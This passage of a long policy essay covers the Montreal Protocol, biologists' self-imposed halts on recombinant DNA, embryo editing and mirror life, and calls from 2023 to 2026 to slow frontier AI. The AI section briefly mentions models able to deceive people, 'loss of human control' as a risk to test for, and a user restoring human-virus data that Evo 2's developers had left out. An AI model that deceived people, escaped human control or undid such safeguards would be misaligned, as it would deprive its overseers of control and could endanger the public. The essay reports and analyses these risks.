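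Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Rich countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and poorer ones got ten extra years. The treaty took effect in 1989, and members strengthened it in 1990, 1992 and 1995, as the Government of Canada's *Montreal Protocol, 1987-1997* (1998) records. The 1990 changes turned the cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and the 1992 changes brought the date forward to 1996. Every country in the United Nations has since joined.

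Members then used the treaty to address climate change. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members agreed to cut HFCs by 80% to 85% over the following decades. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the 198 parties have ratified it, that world production peaked in 2023, and that the cuts should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

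### How the treaty works

Members may not trade CFCs, or products such as refrigerators that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett, who later ran the experiments on uncertain thresholds with Dannenberg, has explained that this matters because no world government can force a country to stay in a treaty. A treaty therefore has to be "self-enforcing", meaning that no member gains by leaving. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation this way. What counts as small depends on the problem, and the limit may be below three countries or may be 200 or more.

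Trade limits can turn a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, in which each country does better to join if enough others have. Suppose a country saves 5 units of wealth by staying outside a treaty but loses 0.1 units in trade for every member. With 20 members, an outsider loses only 2 units and does better to stay out, but once membership passes 50, every outsider has a selfish reason to join. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it, so outsiders faced a large closed market from the start. The limits also discouraged companies from moving their factories to countries that had not joined.

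China and India stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the remedy. In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and China and India joined within two years. The fund is still a source of dispute. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, almost half of it left over from earlier budgets. In July, UNEP, the UN's environment programme, had reported that the treaty's own experts estimated the need at $1.2 billion or more.

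Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on which uses of the chemicals have substitutes. Members can then act on the reports without a new treaty. A two-thirds majority that includes most of the rich members and most of the poor ones can speed up the phase-out of any chemical already on the list, and the decision binds even members who voted against it. Only adding new chemicals, as members did at Kigali, requires separate ratification.

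This rule is the closest thing in international law to the median vote that saved the common pool in Hauser's experiment. Members have hardly tested it, because they have always decided by consensus. UNEP noted in July 2026 that a dispute over a committee seat might force the first vote in forty years. Reluctant governments may be more willing to compromise because they know a majority could overrule them, but that is hard to prove.

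### The recovery, and the gaps

The official 2022 assessment projected that, if policies stay as they are, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that ozone-depleting chemicals over the Antarctic have fallen about a third of the way back to their earlier level since 2000. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

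The ozone hole varies so much with the weather that a single year's hole is poor evidence for or against the treaty. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes its size to unusually strong polar winds and says it would have been even larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

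The treaty has survived at least one serious violation. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, which every member had promised to stop making by 2010, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell back. One violator cannot ruin the ozone layer in a few years, so members had time to find the source and respond.

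The limits also do not apply to chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that very little would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that typically 3.6% of production leaks, compared with 0.5% in the reference forecast, and that this could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), members postponed a decision on these raw materials in 2025. A year later, they could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

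### Why the United States gained by acting alone

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the treaty would be worth to Americans. Barrett used its figures, in 1985 dollars, in his book *Environment and Statecraft*.

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member complies | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |
| The US complies and nobody else does | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |

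Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths. In May 1987, officials estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20% would prevent about 990,000 such deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. The industry itself estimated that a freeze would cost the country about $1 billion.

According to the second row of the table, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent even if no other country had changed course. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) concludes that the country did not face a collective action problem. It still had a strong reason to recruit others, because their compliance was worth another $2,200 billion to it.

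These figures are less exact than they look because they depend on the dollar value placed on each life, how much CFC use would have grown without limits, and the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. At 2% a year, a dollar of benefit fifty years away counts as 37 cents today, but at 6% it counts as only 5 cents, about a seventh as much. Even with that reduction, the gain from acting alone would be around nine times the cost, so acting alone would still be worthwhile unless nearly all of the benefits are much more than fifty years away.

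Several governments acted early without a treaty, and the benefits of restraint might have led others to do the same. But *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, a study of about 30 countries over 13 years, estimates that CFC production would have tripled in fifty years without the protocol. Its data suggest that countries began to cut CFCs on their own only when income reached about $16,000 a head in 1986 dollars. Most of the world was far poorer than that, so acting alone was an option mainly for rich countries.

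### Conscience or self-interest

American officials mostly argued in terms of national advantage. *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a set of notes for the White House's Domestic Policy Council, gives the objective as "an environmental policy in which the benefits outweigh the costs". Sunstein also points out that the United States pressed for limits on CFCs but rejected binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant to limit CFCs but keen on binding limits for greenhouse gases. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) restates this contrast. A country moved mainly by conscience would probably have led on both. This evidence is only suggestive, because ten years and several changes of government separate the two treaties.

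The American analysis also shows signs of moral concern. The economist Stephen DeCanio noted that it used a low discount rate, which gave people not yet born nearly the same weight as the living. Sunstein accepts the point but adds that the future people it counted were Americans. Daniel Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, doubts that such calculations are reliable or explain what governments do.

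The early Scandinavian bans are probably the best evidence for Magraw's view. Sweden used so few CFCs that its own ban could do little to protect Swedes, and scientists had not yet detected any damage. Self-interest does not explain the ban well, though giving up a type of spray can was a small sacrifice. Poorer countries, however, joined the treaty in large numbers only after rich ones offered money.

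Moral concern seems to have started the process, and self-interest was then the main reason governments turned it into law. The Montreal Protocol is therefore only partly a collective ethical decision, and whether it shows a civilizational virtue depends on how much motive matters. It shows that governments can reach a good result without first adopting better values, but it reveals little about how they behave when the right choice would leave them worse off.

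### Climate change

Climate change is the nearest thing to a test of that. Governments copied the ozone model, with a framework convention in 1992, regular scientific assessments, and binding targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The science was at least as old, since a paper had described the danger in 1896. But a handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels, and in 1997 the alternatives were expensive. Sunstein cites an influential estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Critics thought such studies badly understated the benefits, but American politicians of both parties believed the studies, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

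World emissions in 2025 were roughly 54 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, judging by the Ozone Secretariat's figures. UNEP projected in 2025 that present policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 climate talks in Antalya, puts the figure at around 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans. Some projections made before the 2015 Paris Agreement were above 4°C. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the Antalya talks ended without agreement on a proposed "pact". Countries set their own targets under the Paris Agreement and face no penalty for missing them.

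Better treaty design might help a little. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Kigali is one such agreement. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) argues that the Montreal Protocol had already done more than Kyoto to cut greenhouse gases, because CFCs also warm the planet. The falling price of solar and wind power is likely to matter more than treaty design, because it makes the climate problem more like the ozone problem that governments solved in 1987.

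### The four tests

Molina and Rowland noticed the danger before anyone had measured harm, and governments began to act within four years. A treaty with binding limits took thirteen years, and by then the ozone hole had opened. The treaty still came "in time" because the damage is reversible.

People argued about ozone openly, in newspapers, legislatures and shops. The moral question was part of the argument, but officials gave more attention to costs and cancer. Poorer countries had enough influence to win the fund. Only scientists and campaigners spoke for the people of 2060, who will still be living with the hole.

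The decision was binding, and it comes closer to binding everyone than any other agreement considered so far. Members have kept it for almost four decades, through the end of the Cold War and many changes of government. The CFC-11 case shows that they could detect cheating, but their rules did not cover the raw-material leaks.

Negotiators dealing with another technology could copy the treaty's trade limits, fund, regular expert reviews and rule for tightening limits by majority vote, provided that enough large economies want an agreement. Other conditions depend on the technology itself. CFCs came from a few large factories, and anyone with the right instruments could detect them in the air. Substitutes arrived within years, and small violations did little harm. A technology that needs rare materials or very specialized plants could also have few producers, and monitoring might make up for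 the lack of detectable gases. It is much harder to see how a treaty like this could control something that people can copy cheaply and use in secret, especially if a single use could be disastrous.

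## Biologists who held back their own research

Much of modern biology is hard to control by treaty because the equipment fits in an ordinary building, researchers publish their methods, and living things copy themselves. Restraint has therefore depended heavily on the researchers. Three times, biologists have tried to hold back their own work before governments acted: on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, on inheritable changes to human embryos since 2015, and on "mirror life" since 2024.

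### The halt on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. According to Inf'OGM, a French group critical of genetic engineering, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment in 1971 with DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents. His next step would have been to put the virus's genes into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

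By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to combine DNA. Some of them worried that new genes might turn harmless laboratory bacteria into new pathogens (Michigan Public, 2025). In July 1974 Berg and ten other prominent scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the two kinds of experiment that worried them most until an international meeting could assess the risks. The letter had no legal force, but there is no record of anyone ignoring it.

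The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, mostly American scientists, along with representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists, according to an article by Matthew Cobb, republished in part by the Center for Genetics and Society. Nobody had data on how dangerous the experiments were, so the participants agreed to match the precautions to a rough estimate of the danger. Scientists could do the safest work in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments had to wait. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could face lawsuits if anyone was hurt. The next day nearly everyone voted for the plan.

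The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, based its guidelines of June 1976 on the Asilomar statement. The statement also influenced the "biosafety levels" that laboratories around the world still use, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. A university that broke the NIH guidelines could lose its grants. Companies did not depend on grants, so they were free to ignore the guidelines, but few such companies existed yet, and Genentech, the first important one, was two months old.

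The dangers that Berg and his colleagues feared did not appear, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it. But in 1974 nobody could have known that the experiments were safe, and finding out was worth a halt that delayed them by only a few months.

### Weapons, ethics and the public

The organizers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. According to Rice University, people at the time thought the recent treaty banning them had largely settled the matter. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was then setting up a large secret weapons programme that later used the new genetics. The Asilomar safeguards dealt with accidents and could not stop a government that wanted to cause harm.

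The organizers also left out the genetic alteration of human beings and the wider question of who should decide what scientists may do. One practical defence is that people can compromise on how many sealed doors a laboratory needs, while 150 people would hardly have settled the ethics of altering human beings in a few days. Senator Edward Kennedy complained soon afterwards that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt.

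A longer-running criticism is about the example Asilomar set. Hurlbut (2025) argued in *Taking responsibility* that its real legacy was an approach in which scientists govern themselves and the public is expected to trust them. This may protect scientists' freedom for a while, but according to *Taking responsibility* it has ended in "reactive distrust". It is hard to say how much of the later public hostility to genetically modified crops, for example, resulted from who attended Asilomar in 1975.

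When Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderately risky recombinant DNA work in 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, involved residents in deciding whether to allow it. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held crowded public hearings, and the city council asked for a three-month halt, which it later extended. The city then appointed a review board of residents who did not do this kind of research, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months and in January 1977 unanimously recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards.

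The council made this the law in February. The residents had reached nearly the same answer as the scientists, but the city's law bound everyone in Cambridge, including companies, and had the support of people who would have lived next to an accident. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the law did not drive the industry away. The board was much less formal than today's citizens' assemblies, and the city appointed its members rather than choosing them by lot.

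### Asilomar fifty years later

Scientists in several fields now cite Asilomar as a model, and AI researchers have held their own conference there. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes "The Spirit of Asilomar", a meeting of about 300 people from six continents at the same place in February 2025. This time the agenda included biological weapons, as well as AI, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

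The participants issued no joint statement, but over the next three months they drafted and published 27 "entreaties", including one that condemned biological weapons. An entreaty needed the support of only 10% of attendees, or about 30 people, so its publication is weak evidence of what the rest thought. The participants in the 1975 meeting had agreed on one set of rules, but their task was much easier because they had a short list of experiments to consider and many of them ran the laboratories that would have to follow the rules.

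The 2025 meeting also drew some of the old criticism. Civil society groups and academics challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals it might produce. Inf'OGM (2025) objected that it was again a closed event for selected participants. A delegate writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes biotechnology in Africa, was glad to be there but noted that few other Africans attended.

### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

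The 1975 meeting had avoided human genetics, but the subject became urgent after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing DNA. Most medical uses of gene editing affect only the patient. Abdullah (2026), in *Biotechnology*, describes Alyssa Tapley, who had an incurable cancer at 13 and in 2022 became the first person to receive a new treatment using edited immune cells. She cannot pass those edits on. Heritable genome editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child carries the change in nearly every cell and may pass it to descendants.

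In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organizers stated that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing to start a pregnancy until the safety problems had been solved and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The second condition went beyond anything required at Asilomar. The statement did not explain who would measure this consensus or how, and it was not binding.

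In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although fertility clinics already had a simple and reliable way to protect the children of infected fathers. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he meant to copy. Scientists around the world condemned the work within days. A third child was born the following year.

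A Chinese court found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China's 2003 guidelines had already forbidden what he did but set no penalty for it. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans in advance. Some urged him to stop, but none raised the alarm publicly. In 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization recommended a way for people to report such work confidentially. This would help with failures like the one in 2018, when people noticed the danger but nobody with the authority to act heard of it.

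### The unilateralist's curse

Nearly every scientist who could have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo before 2018 chose not to, but it took only one exception for it to happen. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each has to judge whether the step would do more good than harm. Each person may overestimate or underestimate the benefit. If anyone may act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and that person is often too optimistic.

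Suppose ten teams could take a harmful step, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it acceptable. If the teams judge independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. With fifty equally careful teams, that chance rises to about 92%. In practice, teams read the same papers and talk to one another, so their mistakes overlap and the chance that at least one goes ahead would be lower.

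The curse can arise even when all the teams want the same thing and are ready to sacrifice for it, so it is not a collective action problem. He Jiankui's case fits only partly, because the court found he had acted for fame and profit. Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, is a clearer example. Its developers left out the viruses that infect people, but within a month of its publication a user had added them back and shared the result, Rice University reports.

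Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed several remedies. People who could act should share their evidence and reasoning before acting, because this will expose many mistakes. If they cannot talk, each should ask why the others have held back, since their inaction gives a team about to go first some reason to think it has misjudged the matter. The paper's most demanding remedy is a "principle of conformity", by which a person defers to the group, for instance by acting only if most of those able to act would agree.

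Deferring to others does harm when the lone actor is right. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's research on fertilizing human eggs outside the body, and well-known ethicists condemned such work. The two men continued with private money. The first child conceived this way was born in 1978, and millions have followed. Under a rule of conformity, these people might have been born many years later or not at all.

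The size of the loss depends on how many teams have to agree. The table has the same ten teams and adds a beneficial step that each team has only a 30% chance of recognizing as acceptable.

| Rule | Chance that they take the harmful step | Chance that they take the beneficial step |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team may act | 40% | 97% |
| Two teams must agree | 9% | 85% |
| Six teams must agree | about 3 in a million | 5% |

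Asking for a single second opinion (the two-team rule) removes most of the danger and gives up little of the benefit, while majority rule removes nearly all of both. If harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, majority rule does better than the two-team rule only when the damage from a harmful step is more than about nine times the good from a beneficial one. A strict rule would therefore have made little sense for the work of Edwards and Steptoe, where a mistake would have hurt a few families, but it makes much more sense for an organism that might spread without limit.

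The reverse of the curse occurs when any one party can block a step. The most pessimistic or most stubborn party then prevails, and too little gets done, as at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences.

### Moratorium calls and embryo-editing companies

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and two of the inventors of CRISPR editing, called for a global moratorium on heritable editing, in which governments would pledge not to allow it for perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for a couple of years, and judged that its own society broadly agreed. The plan settled some questions that the 2015 statement had left open, but each government would still have decided for itself.

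Other scientists opposed the plan. Some feared that a moratorium would be hard to lift, and others thought detailed standards would be more useful than a ban. The academies did not endorse the plan. They set up a commission, which concluded in 2020 that nobody should try heritable editing until it was reliably safe. The commission also described how a country might eventually introduce it. The organizers of a third summit, in London in 2023, called the practice "unacceptable at this time".

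National law went further than the summits did. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. About thirty European countries have joined a 1997 convention that forbids heritable changes. The United States has a weaker barrier. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to try heritable editing, but it has to renew the ban every year as part of a spending law.

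Investors began to take an interest in 2025. At least three American companies, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, said they were working towards editing embryos. Preventive raised about $30 million, some of it from the technology executives Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong. It promised to publish its findings and to go no further unless the method proved safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that November that the company had looked for countries where the work might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates.

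The companies can argue that heritable editing might one day spare families a terrible disease, and that open research is safer than another secret experiment. Most couples at risk can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so the first argument applies to fewer people than it might seem. The second would be stronger if the companies had agreed to let someone else decide when the method was safe enough. A company that can choose its regulator needs to persuade only one government, so the unilateralist's curse applies to states as well as laboratories.

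In May 2025 three organizations representing cell and gene therapy developers, one of them an industry association, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members treat patients with edits that are not inherited, and another scandal could damage public trust in that work. They therefore have a commercial reason to support restraint, though others in the field have a commercial reason to hurry.

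### The warning about mirror life

Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. No such organism exists. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that mirror organisms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and could plausibly cause catastrophic and irreversible harm.

Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that scientists had raised the danger as early as 1992, but public agencies in the European Union, the United States and China later funded projects aimed at mirror life, some as recently as 2019. *Biological risk from the mirror world* explains that most scientists who had thought about it assumed that mirror organisms would barely interact with natural ones and so would be harmless, but nobody had checked this carefully.

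In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a thorough assessment of the risks of mirror organisms in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that nobody should create these organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary. They also asked funders not to pay for such work and scientists to pause it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Because they were giving up their own project, their warning is better evidence than one from rivals would be.

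Society loses little by giving up mirror organisms. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits in them beyond satisfying curiosity. Individual mirror molecules do have promise as medicines, but they can be made with ordinary chemistry, and the 38 scientists wanted that research to continue. The harder dispute is over where to stop research that falls between the two. A limit close to the finished organism would leave only a short step to disaster, while a much earlier limit would block useful medicine. At a debate in Geneva, Gérard Escher of the foundation GESDA argued for a few clear and narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework, as GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports.

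Some of the 38 helped to set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has supported many meetings. About 100 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, according to AMR.Solutions (2025), and others met in Manchester later that year. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes an October 2025 workshop in Washington, attended by more than 125 people, which focused on how to govern the field and did not debate whether anyone should ever do such work. The US National Academies also held a workshop at the fund's request. In July 2026, the biological-risk newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026) listed upcoming meetings with Africa's science academies and the National University of Singapore.

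These meetings have produced more agreement than binding rules. In February 2026, NTI, an American non-profit, and CACDA, a Chinese arms control association, issued the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, which says mirror organisms "should never be created" and calls for national and international frameworks to prevent their creation. Neither group speaks for its government, but agreement between experts in rival powers is a better start than the Baruch Plan had. A brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, published by the United Nations University, recommends setting policy well before mirror life becomes feasible.

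Governments have been more cautious. In its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the UK government promises to work with experts and industry to understand and reduce the risks of emerging technologies, and lists mirror biology among the longer-term ones. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, November 2026) still described policy discussions as emerging. The firmest decisions have come from funders. According to The Biologist, several in the United States have confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. This constrains scientists who need grants, as the NIH guidelines did, but not anyone with other funding.

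Participants in the Geneva debate also asked who was setting the agenda. Mainstream public agencies had funded the early science, whereas much of the funding for the warnings has come from philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk and the distant future. Cremer and Kemp's objection to a small group speaking for humanity could apply here, though it is weaker against a warning about a global plague. An audience member said that perhaps only twelve countries could afford the research, and asked how the rest of the world could hold them to any red lines they agreed on.

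### Why the halt of 1974 was easier

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Heritable editing, 2015–26 | Mirror life, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | A small number of laboratories, whose leaders mostly knew one another | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Nobody yet |
| Commercial interest | Very little | Small but growing | Little in organisms, more in molecules |
| Closeness of the technology | Already possible | Possible, and carried out in 2018 | Probably 10 to 30 years away |
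| Who was heard | Mostly American scientists, then the residents of Cambridge | Mostly scientists, ethicists and national academies | Scientists and security experts from many countries, and hardly any of the public |

The curse suggests why group size matters. In 1974 the scientists who signed the letter could telephone many of the people who might ignore it, and most American laboratories relied on the same funder. Each also lost little by halting for a few months, since their competitors had stopped too. By 2018 far too many people had the necessary skills for anyone to know them all.

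Berg thought commercial interest was decisive. Looking back in 2008, he wrote that scientists in publicly funded institutions should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. The fact that companies are now working on embryos supports his view. The industry association's call for a moratorium is some evidence against it, although the association's members were asking other companies to stop.

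Mirror life has the most favourable conditions of the three, because hardly anyone stands to profit and nobody has to stop anything that already works. It is at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when changing course is easy but the dangers are usually unclear, and here researchers think they know enough about the danger to choose a direction. But the advantage will shrink. Ireland reports that the UN board warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so that more people could attempt it. That would increase the number of teams in the calculation above. The estimate of 10 to 30 years may also prove too long. *Biological risk from the mirror world* excluded any acceleration from AI when it put the danger decades away, and the UK government now reports that AI is speeding up biological discovery.

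### The four tests

Biologists noticed the danger early in all of these cases. Leaders of the field warned about recombinant DNA before it had caused any known harm. The 2015 summit took place three years before the first gene-edited children were born. The 1992 warning about mirror life had no visible effect for three decades, so the danger only counts as noticed from 2024. That is still long before anyone could create such an organism.

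The moral debate has been open, but few groups have taken part. The Asilomar meeting put ethics aside, and people outside science had a real say over recombinant DNA in only a few places, such as Cambridge. Newspapers and national academies have discussed heritable editing at length, but nobody has organized the worldwide discussion that "broad societal consensus" would seem to require, and the people with the most at stake are children who do not yet exist. The 38 scientists invited arguments against their conclusion about mirror life and asked for the views of poorer countries, which might suffer most, but so far mainly experts have replied.

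Scientists' agreements to hold back research have become binding only when a funder or government adopted them, as the NIH and Cambridge did for recombinant DNA and many national parliaments did for heritable editing. No worldwide rule covers heritable editing, so a determined company can look for a country without a rule against it. Mirror life is covered only by declarations and funders' conditions.

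Researchers kept to the 1974 halt until they had agreed on a replacement, and the NIH loosened its rules openly as evidence of safety accumulated. He Jiankui broke the norm against heritable editing less than three years after the summit stated it, and the authorities learned of the pregnancies too late to prevent the births. Ireland reports that no group is known to be trying to create mirror life. Nobody can do so yet, so it is too early to tell whether researchers would still hold back if they could.

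## Artificial intelligence: calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

Biologists lose little by giving up mirror life, because it does not exist yet and few people want it. AI is already useful and very profitable, and several companies are competing to make it more capable than people. Since 2023, many people, recently including the heads of some of these companies, have called for slower development of frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time). By early December 2026, no government had limited how fast anyone may develop it.

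### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, an American non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. Developers and outside experts should use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk.

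No major company paused, and within months Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He compared such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The argument is reasonable for technical research but weaker for politics, because testing agencies, inspection methods and treaties take years to set up, and people could have started on them without a powerful model to examine.

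On 22 October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

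The first letter proposed a short halt at a level of capability that everyone could recognize. The second proposed a halt with no fixed length and did not explain who would judge whether its conditions had been met. Similarly, the organizers of the 2015 summit on gene editing had asked for "broad societal consensus" without explaining who would judge whether it existed. No government adopted the ban proposed in the second letter.

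### Amodei's June essay

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or substantially slowing AI was not feasible. In June he turned to what governments should do in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. His argument applies the premise that judgment grows more slowly than power to the speeds of lawmaking and AI development.

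Amodei also cited the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic had asked for so little regulation until then. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have made companies work hard on the wrong precautions. Anthropic had learned from its own safety policy that minor requirements could take up 95% of the effort while the policy left out larger risks. It therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

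By June Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. One of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview, had proved so good at finding security flaws that it threatened banks and public infrastructure. He proposed rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine every large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block any model that failed. He added that AI might soon need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear material.

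For the rest of the world, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to rivals. It would try to make membership attractive enough that other countries eventually joined. The Montreal Protocol used trade in a similar way, but any country could join it by giving up certain chemicals. Amodei's coalition would also require members to reject AI-powered repression, so China would have to change how it governs before it could join. The Decoder called the proposal Cold War logic.

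The US government showed the same week that it could act quickly. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that the essay appeared on 11 June, and that on 12 June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department did not need to wait for Congress. Its order restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from building better ones.

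### The employees' statement

In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society might need to "buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

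This is a good description of a collective action problem by people who are caught in one. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that would make a slowdown possible, because no such tools existed. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. The work they requested could have begun at the time of the first open letter, more than three years earlier.

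### The September call to "pace the frontier"

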